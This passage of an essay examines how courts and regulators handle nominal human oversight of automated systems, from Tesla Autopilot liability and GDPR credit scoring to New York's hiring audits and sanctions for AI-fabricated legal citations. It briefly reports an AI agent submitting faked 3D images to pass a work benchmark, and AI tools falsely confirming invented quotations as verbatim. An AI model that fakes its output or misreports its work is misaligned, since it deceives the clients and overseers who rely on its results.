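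Watching a road is more interesting than watching a blank dial, so an experiment with drivers is more relevant. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 106 drivers on a test track supervised a very reliable system for half an hour while following another car. The car in front then swerved away, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag in the lane. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still hit the object while looking at it. Explaining the system's limits beforehand didn't prevent this. Some of the drivers who crashed may have taken a test-track obstacle less seriously than a real one. Still, watching the road was not enough, because these drivers expected the car to deal with what they saw.

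Whether a driver could have braked depends on how much time she had. Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) reviewed 25 studies in which people took control back from an automated car. On average, the car gave about 6.4 seconds' notice and drivers reacted in about 3 seconds. The paper also reports an experiment in which 26 people in a simulator were asked to take over at 70 miles per hour when nothing was wrong. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for people who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for people who had been reading, and the slowest took nearly 26 seconds. In an earlier simulator study, Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers given five seconds' notice reacted faster than those given seven, but made worse decisions.

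Most of these studies simulate Level 3, where drivers may look away from the road. A driver supervising a Level 2 system should react faster, and in many Level 2 crashes the driver has plenty of time. In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, examined sixteen crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact.

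The driver usually could have braked if she had been paying attention, but the evidence suggests that supervising a good system makes it harder to stay attentive. The crash may not be entirely her fault, because two parties can cause the same crash. In Florida, as in other states, an act can be a legal cause of an injury without being the main one.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida, to Key Largo, about a hundred miles away. On Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road, Autopilot was engaged and limited the car to 45 miles per hour, so he pressed the accelerator and went up to 62 while the car continued to steer. He was on the phone with an airline to book a flight, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. He dropped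 the phone and reached to the floor for it.

The road ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign, and a Chevrolet Tahoe was parked on the far side. Two young people on a date, Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. McGee's car ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck them both. Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Angulo was seriously injured. McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking."

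The agreed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) count against both McGee and Tesla. McGee would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or eleven seconds at his speed, and he admitted that spotting stop signs was his job. But the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, and it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact and showed a visual alert, which did not help McGee because he was looking at the floor.

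Autopilot locked drivers out when they ignored its warnings to pay attention, and Tesla called each lockout a "strikeout". It had recorded 23 strikeouts for McGee in three months, including one on that drive. He could cancel each one by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive.

McGee settled separately with the victims' side. Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, and in June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims a jury should hear. She dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented its cars, because neither victim had relied on anything the company said. The name "Autopilot" was still an issue in the claim that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Judge Bloom thought the relevant question was whether people know it is dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she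 left that to the jury.

The plaintiffs had evidence about the name Autopilot. Years before the crash, Tesla had released a video stating that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", and NHTSA had concluded that the name was misleading. But nothing showed that McGee had seen the video, and the plaintiffs' expert, Mary Cummings, had no study showing that the word confuses users. McGee did say that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes, which suggests that he overestimated the system, whatever the reason.

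The theory about missing limits was stronger. Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but let them turn it on anywhere, including Card Sound Road. By 2019, drivers could not turn on Cadillac's Super Cruise on roads it wasn't designed for. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious crashes, had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers in 2017. Tesla replied that at Level 2 the driver decides when and where to use the system. The plaintiffs also said Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.

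In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million in compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* calls the verdict a major vindication of the plaintiffs' theory of defect. A jury had cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in 2023, but Tesla argued there that the driver had been drinking and that nothing showed he had turned Autopilot on, according to Fortune (2023).

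### After the verdict

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) called the crash "entirely the doing of a driver who was reckless in the extreme". It said tests of the most advanced 2019 cars showed that none could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. This is a good answer to the complaint that the car didn't brake, but a weaker answer to the other complaints. If the car had blocked Autopilot on that road, McGee would have had to steer for himself, and the car wouldn't have needed to brake for the Tahoe.

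Tesla has a stronger argument about causation. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. Nobody can rerun the drive with Autopilot off, so the jury had to make the plausible but unproven inference that a man who received 23 strikeouts and carried on would have been more careful if he had been steering himself.

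Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

The punitive damages are the part most likely to shrink. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensation. Judge Bloom measured the cap from the full $129 million, which allows $387 million. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argue that the cap should be measured from Tesla's own share, which would allow about $128 million. They rely on a 2023 tobacco case in which Florida's highest court used the reduced figure. They also cite *Tesla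 v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court in 2025 refused punitive damages over a similar Autopilot crash, partly because Tesla had met industry standards and warned drivers repeatedly.

They argue more broadly that Tesla might have owed nothing if it had sold a car with no driver assistance, and that a rule with this effect discourages useful safety features. But a car that takes over the steering gives its driver a reason to stop watching the road, and a company that creates a risk usually has some duty to limit it. The argument would be stronger if the technology of 2019 could not have limited Autopilot to suitable roads.

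Florida legislators have considered changing the law instead. Electrek reports that a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can refile it. Florida's attorney general has since made overlapping arguments to the Eleventh Circuit.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs some of the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the person nearest an automated system often absorbs the blame in a similar way, despite having had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly an aircraft they no longer understood,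 and much of the blame fell on them.

Perhaps the clearest road example is a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but didn't identify her as a pedestrian about to cross its path, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while the system drove. Rafaela Vasquez, employed to supervise the system, had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

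*Benavides* weakens Elish's claim as a prediction about juries. Tesla blamed the driver entirely, but the jury assigned a third of the fault to the company and added punitive damages. The case is a poor test of her idea, though, because McGee had plenty of control. He chose the speed, made the phone call and could have looked up at any point in eleven seconds, so holding him mostly responsible isn't obviously unfair. A better test would be a driver who watched the road for an hour and then reacted half a second too late.

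The victims were also bystanders. Most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers, according to Marquette Law School's account of the verdict, and a driver who sued Tesla with the same 67–33 split of fault would recover nothing in most states, including Ohio, where the doctor lives. For injured drivers, the law still works much as Elish describes.

Since the verdict, most cases have ended without a ruling. Tesla has settled several, including one over a fatal crash in September 2026 (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). Settlements compensate families but set no precedent for other courts.

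### Claiming that a human was in charge

A carmaker can exaggerate the human's part to avoid blame, much as people who game copyright and patent rules exaggerate it to gain a right. On the jury's figures in *Benavides*, each percentage point of fault shifted from Tesla to the driver saves Tesla $1.29 million in compensation. If the cap on punitive damages depends on Tesla's share, as the company argues, each point would also lower the cap by $3.87 million.

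The easiest way for a carmaker to put the driver in charge is to say so in the owner's manual. McGee never read the pages of warnings in Tesla's manual, and the plaintiffs argued that the electronic version on the touchscreen was hard to find. Judge Bloom let a jury decide whether that was Tesla's fault. She also held that the messages on the screen weren't adequate warnings as a matter of law, because they told drivers what to do without saying that disobeying might kill somebody. Written terms still help a company, and Tesla's repeated warnings counted in its favour in *Banner*.

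A system could also hand back control just before impact so that the company can say a person was driving. In the sixteen crashes that NHTSA examined in 2022, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact, on average. NHTSA did not find that this was a trick, though many people took it as proof of one. An innocent explanation is that a system often detects that it can't cope only when it is about to hit something. A late handback also wouldn't keep a serious crash out of official statistics, because federal rules require companies to report such crashes if the system was engaged within 30 seconds beforehand. Tesla says its own safety figures count crashes in which Autopilot switched off up to five seconds before. A late handback is more useful in a press statement, where "Autopilot was not engaged at the time of impact" can be true but misleading.

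In June 2026 a Tesla ran off a street in Texas at 73 miles per hour and into a house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. In *Benavides* the pedal never went past 20%, and both sides agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree. The Next Web (2026) notes that hitting the wrong pedal would normally be a complete defence for the carmaker, but that the *Benavides* verdict has made this less certain. If the Texas driver simply floored the accelerator, the case against Tesla is much weaker than it was in *Benavides*.

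The most effective way for a maker to keep the driver legally in charge is to improve the system, keep selling it as Level 2, and let the driver's attention fade. This requires no deception. If a car needs its driver to step in once every 10,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year will get to practice about once a year and will otherwise learn to expect that nothing will happen. The driver still legally counts as the check on the system. NHTSA described Autopilot as having a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority", meaning that it did much of the driving but little to make sure that anyone was watching.

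Better monitoring can narrow that gap. After NHTSA's investigation, Tesla recalled its cars to add more controls on drivers, and Cummings thought the new version would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot before the crash. But Tesla didn't confine Autopilot to suitable roads, and NHTSA opened a second investigation after 20 more crashes. Cameras can now check where a driver is looking, but they can't detect whether she expects to have to act, and the problem on the test track was that drivers didn't expect to.

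Tesla has since retired the Autopilot name. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, undid a class action by buyers who felt misled by the company's self-driving claims, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*.

### Four seconds

Suppose the doctor buys a Level 3 car. She is reading the news on its screen, as she is allowed to, when an alarm signals her to take over. Four seconds later, the car hits a stalled truck.

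She needs part of those four seconds to brake. If a car travels at speed v and brakes at a rate a, the latest she can start braking and still stop in time is 4 − v/(2a) seconds after the alarm. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 7 metres per second every second, so she has 2.7 seconds to look up, understand what is happening and start braking hard at 40 miles per hour, and 1.8 seconds at 70. The average reaction time in the studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed was about 3 seconds, so she would probably hit the truck at either speed, though more slowly at 40.

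The driver needed time to look up, but the car could have braked as soon as the alarm sounded and stopped well short of the truck. The United Nations regulation on Level 3 lane-keeping systems, which applies in Europe and Japan, requires the car to brake for an imminent collision. After an ordinary request to take over, the car must also generally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. German law requires the request to come early enough for the driver to respond. The United States has no equivalent federal rule, so a court there would ask whether the maker's design was reasonable and whether the driver acted as a careful person would. On these facts she has done nothing wrong, and the maker should bear the loss.

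She would share the blame if the car had been asking her to take over for twenty seconds and she had ignored it. The final four seconds would then hardly matter. She would also share the blame if the danger had been obvious from the passenger seat, for example because of flares and a police officer waving traffic aside. German law requires drivers to take over in obvious cases even without a request.

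The case is harder if she was asleep. She broke the rules, because a Level 3 user has to be able to respond. But at 70 miles per hour a typical reader would have hit the truck too, so her sleeping may have made no difference. At 40 an alert reader might just have managed to stop, and a jury could reasonably assign her part of the fault.

If the maker had sold the same car, with the same software, as Level 2, the alarm would have been an extra warning to a driver who should already have been watching the truck, rather than a request to take over that came too late. The maker's lawyers would begin by pointing to the news article on her screen.

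## Human involvement in decisions about people and in court filings

A bank, like a carmaker, can benefit from having a person nominally in charge. If software by itself refuses a loan to an applicant in Frankfurt, EU law gives the applicant special rights against the bank. If the software gives the applicant a low score and a clerk then clicks "refuse", the bank can argue that those rights don't apply.

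Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously, as being refused a loan does. An organisation may still automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if a law authorises it, or if it is necessary for a contract with the person. If the organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can give their view, contest the decision and have a human look at it.

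Read literally, the word "solely" would let a bank take its whole lending system outside Article 22 by having a clerk glance at each score, even if the clerk never disagreed. European data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018, which say that an organisation can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court applied much the same idea to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their involvement was little more than symbolic.

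Both answers depend on knowing what the reviewer actually did, which outsiders can rarely see. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice avoided this problem.

### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant whom the court papers call OQ, and OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision.

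This left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court was worried about this gap in protection. If the lender's refusal counted as the only decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how the scoring worked.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. Having a bank clerk make the final decision therefore doesn't stop the score from counting as an automated decision if the clerk nearly always follows it.

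This closes the simplest version of the loophole, but "strongly" is a matter of degree, and the evidence for it can be ambiguous. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its clerks may be following the score, or they may be reading each file and agreeing, because people with low scores often are bad risks. The more accurate the score is, the harder it is to tell from the refusal rate which of these the clerks are doing. It would help to know what they saw besides the score, and whether they ever overrode it for a reason they could state. The refusal rate can also be manipulated, since a bank could approve one low scorer in five at random to make its decisions look independent, without anyone considering a single file.

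### Britain's definition and the EU's drafts

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A clerk who only clicks to approve a decision would not count as meaningful involvement. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

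But the same Act makes it easier for a British lender to decide without the clerk. The lender may now automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits where it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention.

I think the two changes fit together better than critics of either might expect. A lender has much less reason to pretend that a person reviewed a decision if it can decide without one by giving notice and offering an appeal. But then only people who complain get a human review, and people who don't know their rights seldom complain. It is also unclear what counts as "meaningful" human involvement, since reviewers who are trying hard can still follow a machine's mistakes, as the experiments with radiologists showed.

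In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, seems to have shared the concern. Its first compromise text apparently dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), and the Council's *Explanatory Note* (2026) says the April draft "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions".

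The April draft does loosen the contract exception, in a recital (a passage that explains how to read the law). A lender wouldn't have to show that automation was the only possible way to take the decision, so it could rely on the exception to automate small online loans even if a clerk could have handled them. As in Britain, this gives the lender less reason to employ a token clerk, because it can openly use software and offer human review afterwards.

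The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament also has a position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation, reports in *Digital Omnibus* that a split within the largest party group, the EPP, halted discussions there for a time. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording, and neither the Commission's proposal nor the April draft would remove "solely".

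### New York's hiring law

New York City's hiring-tool law, Local Law 144, makes it easier for employers to avoid coverage by citing a person's role in the decision. The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates, but only if the employer uses the output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's narrow definition, this means relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, such as a recruiter's opinion.

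Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use a covered tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). The auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects each group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) also lists problems with the audits' data, metrics and coverage of demographic groups.

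An employer can avoid the audit by choosing the right weights for its hiring criteria. Suppose it averages three ratings of each candidate, one from the software, one from a recruiter and one from a manager. The tool falls outside the law because its rating counts no more than the others. But if the recruiter and the manager give nearly everybody seven out of ten, only the software's rating varies much, and it determines who gets the job. A court following the SCHUFA case would look at that pattern, whereas in New York the stated weights could be enough to avoid the audit.

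Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered" and reports that only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months.

The main study of compliance is *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Matias and colleagues. They had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and the students found audit reports from 18 of them and notices to candidates from 13. The study can't show how many of the other 373 employers, if any, were breaking the law. The law wouldn't apply to those that use no such software or give it less weight than an interview. Because those employers don't have to publish a statement that the law doesn't apply, outsiders can't distinguish them from employers that are breaking it.

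It is unknown how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If 20 did, 18 audits would mean 90% compliance. If 200 did, compliance would be 9%. Wright and colleagues chose their title because an employer's silence has no clear meaning under this law, which is a sharper criticism than an accusation of evasion. Neither the public nor the city can tell whether employers are obeying the law.

In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, found the city's enforcement ineffective. The city's enforcement agency had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. This is better evidence of evasion than the students' count, although the auditors couldn't always tell whether the law covered a company. The agency had also received only two complaints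 in two years, which isn't surprising because a rejected candidate has no way of learning how much weight a score had.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

American lawyers must also sign work that AI may have done, but the consequences are quite different. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that it has a proper basis in law and fact, after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". This applies whether the lawyer, an assistant or an AI system wrote the text.

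Brian Mitchell, a patent lawyer in San Francisco, represented the firearms accessories maker Magpul in a lawsuit over ammunition magazines. The judge had to decide what ten terms in two patents meant, and Mitchell submitted a chart of Magpul's proposed meanings. Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* reports that he supported them with 22 citations to the patents' written descriptions and 26 to the record of their examination at the Patent Office, and that only two of the 48 were real.

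Mitchell had uploaded the documents, asked the AI to confirm that its quotations were verbatim, and then asked it to check its work again. It did both. He then gave the results to a second AI system, which he told the judge "did not catch these errors". He said both systems were "top of the line".

The judge indicated that any sanction should fall on Mitchell, not on Magpul, and Mitchell lost the leading role in the case. The Patent Office then publicly reprimanded him, in what IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites* (2026) describes as the first order of its kind. Kline (2026), in *In re Mitchell*, focuses on the failure of the second AI. The failure is striking because the task was so simple that Mitchell could have checked whether the quotations appeared in the documents with 48 ordinary text searches.

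Rule 11 doesn't forbid lawyers from using one AI system to check another's work. Mitchell got into trouble because the chart was false and he had signed it. Other courts have shown as little interest in who wrote what. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, punished lawyers for fake citations. It presumably didn't know whether they had used AI, because they hadn't seriously answered its questions (Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*). Another court, quoted in AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*, wrote that lawyers' duties of competence and candour "apply no matter the tools attorneys use".

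### What a token human is worth

A bank or a New York employer can avoid a legal duty by having a person take part in a decision, which gives it a reason to include someone who does very little. A lawyer's signature, by contrast, creates a duty, so adding a second lawyer who doesn't read the brief gains a firm nothing and puts that lawyer at legal risk too.

In Kansas, a lawyer put citations from ChatGPT into a brief, meaning to check them, but didn't. The judge sanctioned four lawyers on his side, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*. In a Delaware case, the local lawyer received a brief at the last minute. Few roles in the legal profession are closer to that of a token human, but the judge found that he too had broken the rules of professional conduct. She fined only his two colleagues, after he took responsibility for the errors, according to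 Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

"Reasonable inquiry" is also a standard for how much work somebody did, so the contrast isn't perfect. A lawyer could argue that checking a brief with two good AI systems was reasonable, and in some future case that may be right. But judges normally consider that question only after a filing turns out to be wrong. The lawyer then has to explain the error, whereas an employer who avoids New York's law doesn't have to explain anything.

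Liability hasn't made lawyers careful, though. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) counted more than 225 federal cases in the first three months of the year. The penalties are often small. The Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for a reply brief that AI had largely or entirely drafted, even though she had not been fully open about it. Bobb (2026), in *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions*, finds that the Sixth Circuit has been severe, while the Seventh only admonished a lawyer whose errors were few and harmless.

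Apart from the wording of Rule 11, courts have the advantage that an opposing party is likely to catch false claims. Mitchell's opponents had the same documents he did and every reason to look up his quotations, so the chance of detection in the earlier model of false claims is high. A rejected loan applicant has no opposing lawyer reading the file, and the file may contain no single fact that proves the refusal wrong. Making the bank's clerk sign for each refusal would do little for that applicant unless somebody also checked a sample of the refusals.

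The same limit applies in court to errors that are harder to spot than a fake quotation. If an AI system writes a brief in which every citation is real but the client's best argument is missing, the other side has no reason to point out the omission.

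## How each rule is likely to weaken

A rule that requires a minimum human contribution can weaken without being repealed. As AI does more of the work, judges and officials may accept less and less human work as enough (erosion). People may also claim a human contribution that meets the rule's wording but defeats its purpose (gaming). If the rule holds, a growing share of what people make with AI will not meet it.

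If the Copyright Office began registering pictures made from one short prompt, like the Ohio doctor's picture of a child with an inhaler, the rule would have eroded. If the doctor told the Office that she drew the picture herself, she would be gaming the rule. If she told the truth and the Office refused to register it, the rule would have held, and anybody could copy the picture.

Judges tend to relax a requirement when the claimant seems deserving and a generous ruling would harm no one else in the case. A rule is easiest to game when the claimant also holds the only evidence, as the chemist's employer does. A rule is more likely to hold if someone with money at stake can see the evidence and sue over it. This is why lawyers' fake citations come to light, while a bank clerk's token review of a loan rarely does.

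### How photographs became easy to protect

The Supreme Court's 1884 ruling for Sarony did not decide whether ordinary photographs could be copyrighted. In *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing Co.* (1903), a case about circus posters, Justice Holmes wrote that even a very modest grade of art contains something that belongs to one person alone, and that judges shouldn't rule on artistic worth. Judge Learned Hand applied this to photographs in 1921, reasoning that even the simplest photograph is affected by the photographer's personal influence. In 1968 a New York court found enough creativity in Abraham Zapruder's home movie of the Kennedy assassination because Zapruder had chosen the camera, the film, the lens and where to stand.

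Copyright thus expanded from Sarony's studio portraits to almost any snapshot in 37 years, under much the same legal idea of an author. Publishers and photographers gained from each step. Those who lost were mostly copiers, who made unsympathetic defendants. Nobody could check what a photographer had chosen, and judges eventually stopped asking about those choices.

In return, courts protected only what the photographer contributed, as in the case of the piggyback photograph. They also required a minimum contribution, so in 1999 a New York court refused copyright in exact photographs of old paintings because the photographs were meant to add nothing.

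Zapruder's case is the most useful one for AI users. The judge credited choices that Zapruder made before filming, though none of them determined what would happen in front of the lens. Li's choice of models and settings in the Beijing case looks rather similar, although the comparison is imperfect because an image generator, unlike a camera, adds composition of its own. Judges who wanted to be generous to AI users would still have a line of cases to follow.

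### How a heart diagnosis left the clinic

In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers instead of pumping. An electric shock can restore the beat, but it doesn't help every kind of cardiac arrest, so the heart's rhythm has to be checked first. For decades a clinician did this. An automated external defibrillator checks the rhythm itself and allows a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock can treat. The bystander sticks on two pads and presses a button when the device prompts them.

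The clinician's part in defibrillation shrank in stages. Ambulance crews got defibrillators first, then police officers and security guards. Doctors still had to prescribe the devices, and many states wanted a physician to oversee each defibrillator programme, so a doctor approved the device without seeing the patient. In 2000 Congress shielded bystanders who used one in good faith from most lawsuits. In 2004 the FDA let a company sell a home model without a prescription.

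Some of the reasons this went smoothly don't apply to prescriptions. Without treatment, the chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth with every minute, so the usual alternative to the machine was no diagnosis at all. Makers could test the software against recorded rhythms with known answers. The benefit was also easy to see. Valenzuela and colleagues reported in 2000 that among people who collapsed in casinos with this rhythm and were treated by security officers using the devices, 53% survived to leave hospital. Cardiologists campaigned for the change, and few of them lost income from it.

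Utah's system resembles the defibrillator in one respect, since a doctor approves the procedure instead of each patient's case. But a prescription renewal can usually wait a day, and doctors disagree about when one is right.

### How fast the machines are taking over the work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best measure for this purpose because its tasks resemble commissions. It uses 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, from architecture to video production. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. AI agents received the client's brief and files, and human graders decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

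In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, put the record at 16.1% in July 2026. Part of that increase came from a larger budget, up to $150 a project against $50 for rival models, and from a second agent that criticized the work as a demanding client would. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published with the models' launch, reported 41.3% in November. If the odds of success kept growing at that rate, the best system would succeed on about 95% of these projects by the end of 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and the remaining projects may be harder.

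The source of the gains matters little to the legal question, because in all of these projects the client wrote a brief and accepted or rejected the result, and American courts don't treat either act as authorship. The index therefore measures how much paid work a client can now get while contributing nothing that counts as authorship. It probably overstates this somewhat, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to the client along the way, and clients might contribute more in those conversations.

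Models have done less well on other tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and the top models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard the group expects of an employee.

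AI systems were also poor judges of such work in July. Automated graders for the Remote Labor Index overrated one model nearly threefold and another by about two and a half times, according to 新智元. One model had submitted faked pictures of a 3D object, and a grader could find this out only by opening the 3D file. A person who approves work from its summary would also miss such a fake.

Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve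 a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows a median forecast of 40% on the FrontierMath benchmark for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. However, the forecasters were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or jobs by now.

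Law is slower still. Thaler applied to register his picture in 2018, and the Supreme Court ended the case in 2026. The forecasts below, which run to the end of 2028 and the end of 2031, therefore assume that AI systems keep improving quickly and courts keep their usual pace. All the probabilities are the author's own rough estimates.

### Copyright: gaming first, then erosion

For the next two years, most people who want copyright in AI images will disclose little about how they made them, because nobody checks and copying rarely leads to a lawsuit. The Copyright Office will keep registering arrangements and edits of these images, and image software will keep getting better at making exactly the change a user asks for.

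Someone with a full record of step-by-step corrections will eventually sue a business that copied their picture and has no good excuse. Judges relaxed the requirements for photographers in cases like that. The author puts the chance that a federal court will have protected at least some features of a picture made by written instructions alone at 30% by the end of 2028 and 65% by the end of 2031. The protection would probably be thin. The chance that an American court will have given copyright to the output of a single short prompt is about 3% by 2028 and 12% by 2031.

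Software companies will push the same way. Guadamuz thinks that either a great deal of software will have no protection or the law will accommodate AI-written code, and he suspects that existing law may already be able to do so. He cites a survey in which two-thirds of technology leaders said their companies used AI to write or rework a significant amount of code. Few large companies would gain from a rule that denied protection to AI-written code, since most now have some.

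The first sign would be the Copyright Office registering a picture that its maker corrected only through plain-English instructions, or dropping its caveat about current technology. A defeat for Allen would be weak evidence against this forecast, because he claimed the entire picture and withheld his prompts. The forecast would be wrong if an appeals court held that an author must personally execute the expression, so that no instructions could be enough. Copyright's human authorship rule would then hold, and the share of new pictures that nobody owns would grow every year.

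### Patents: gaming, with a late reckoning

The Patent Office already takes applicants' word for who the inventor is, and it has little time to check. Patent applications worldwide rose to 3.7 million in 2024, the fastest growth since 2018, according to PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026). The five largest patent offices have agreed to cooperate more closely on AI, but their stated aim is to examine applications better and faster.

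So applicants will keep naming a person, and for many inventions that person will have done little more than read the AI's answer. The author expects that at the end of 2028 the Office still won't routinely ask what AI contributed (80% likely), and that the same will be true at the end of 2031 (65%).

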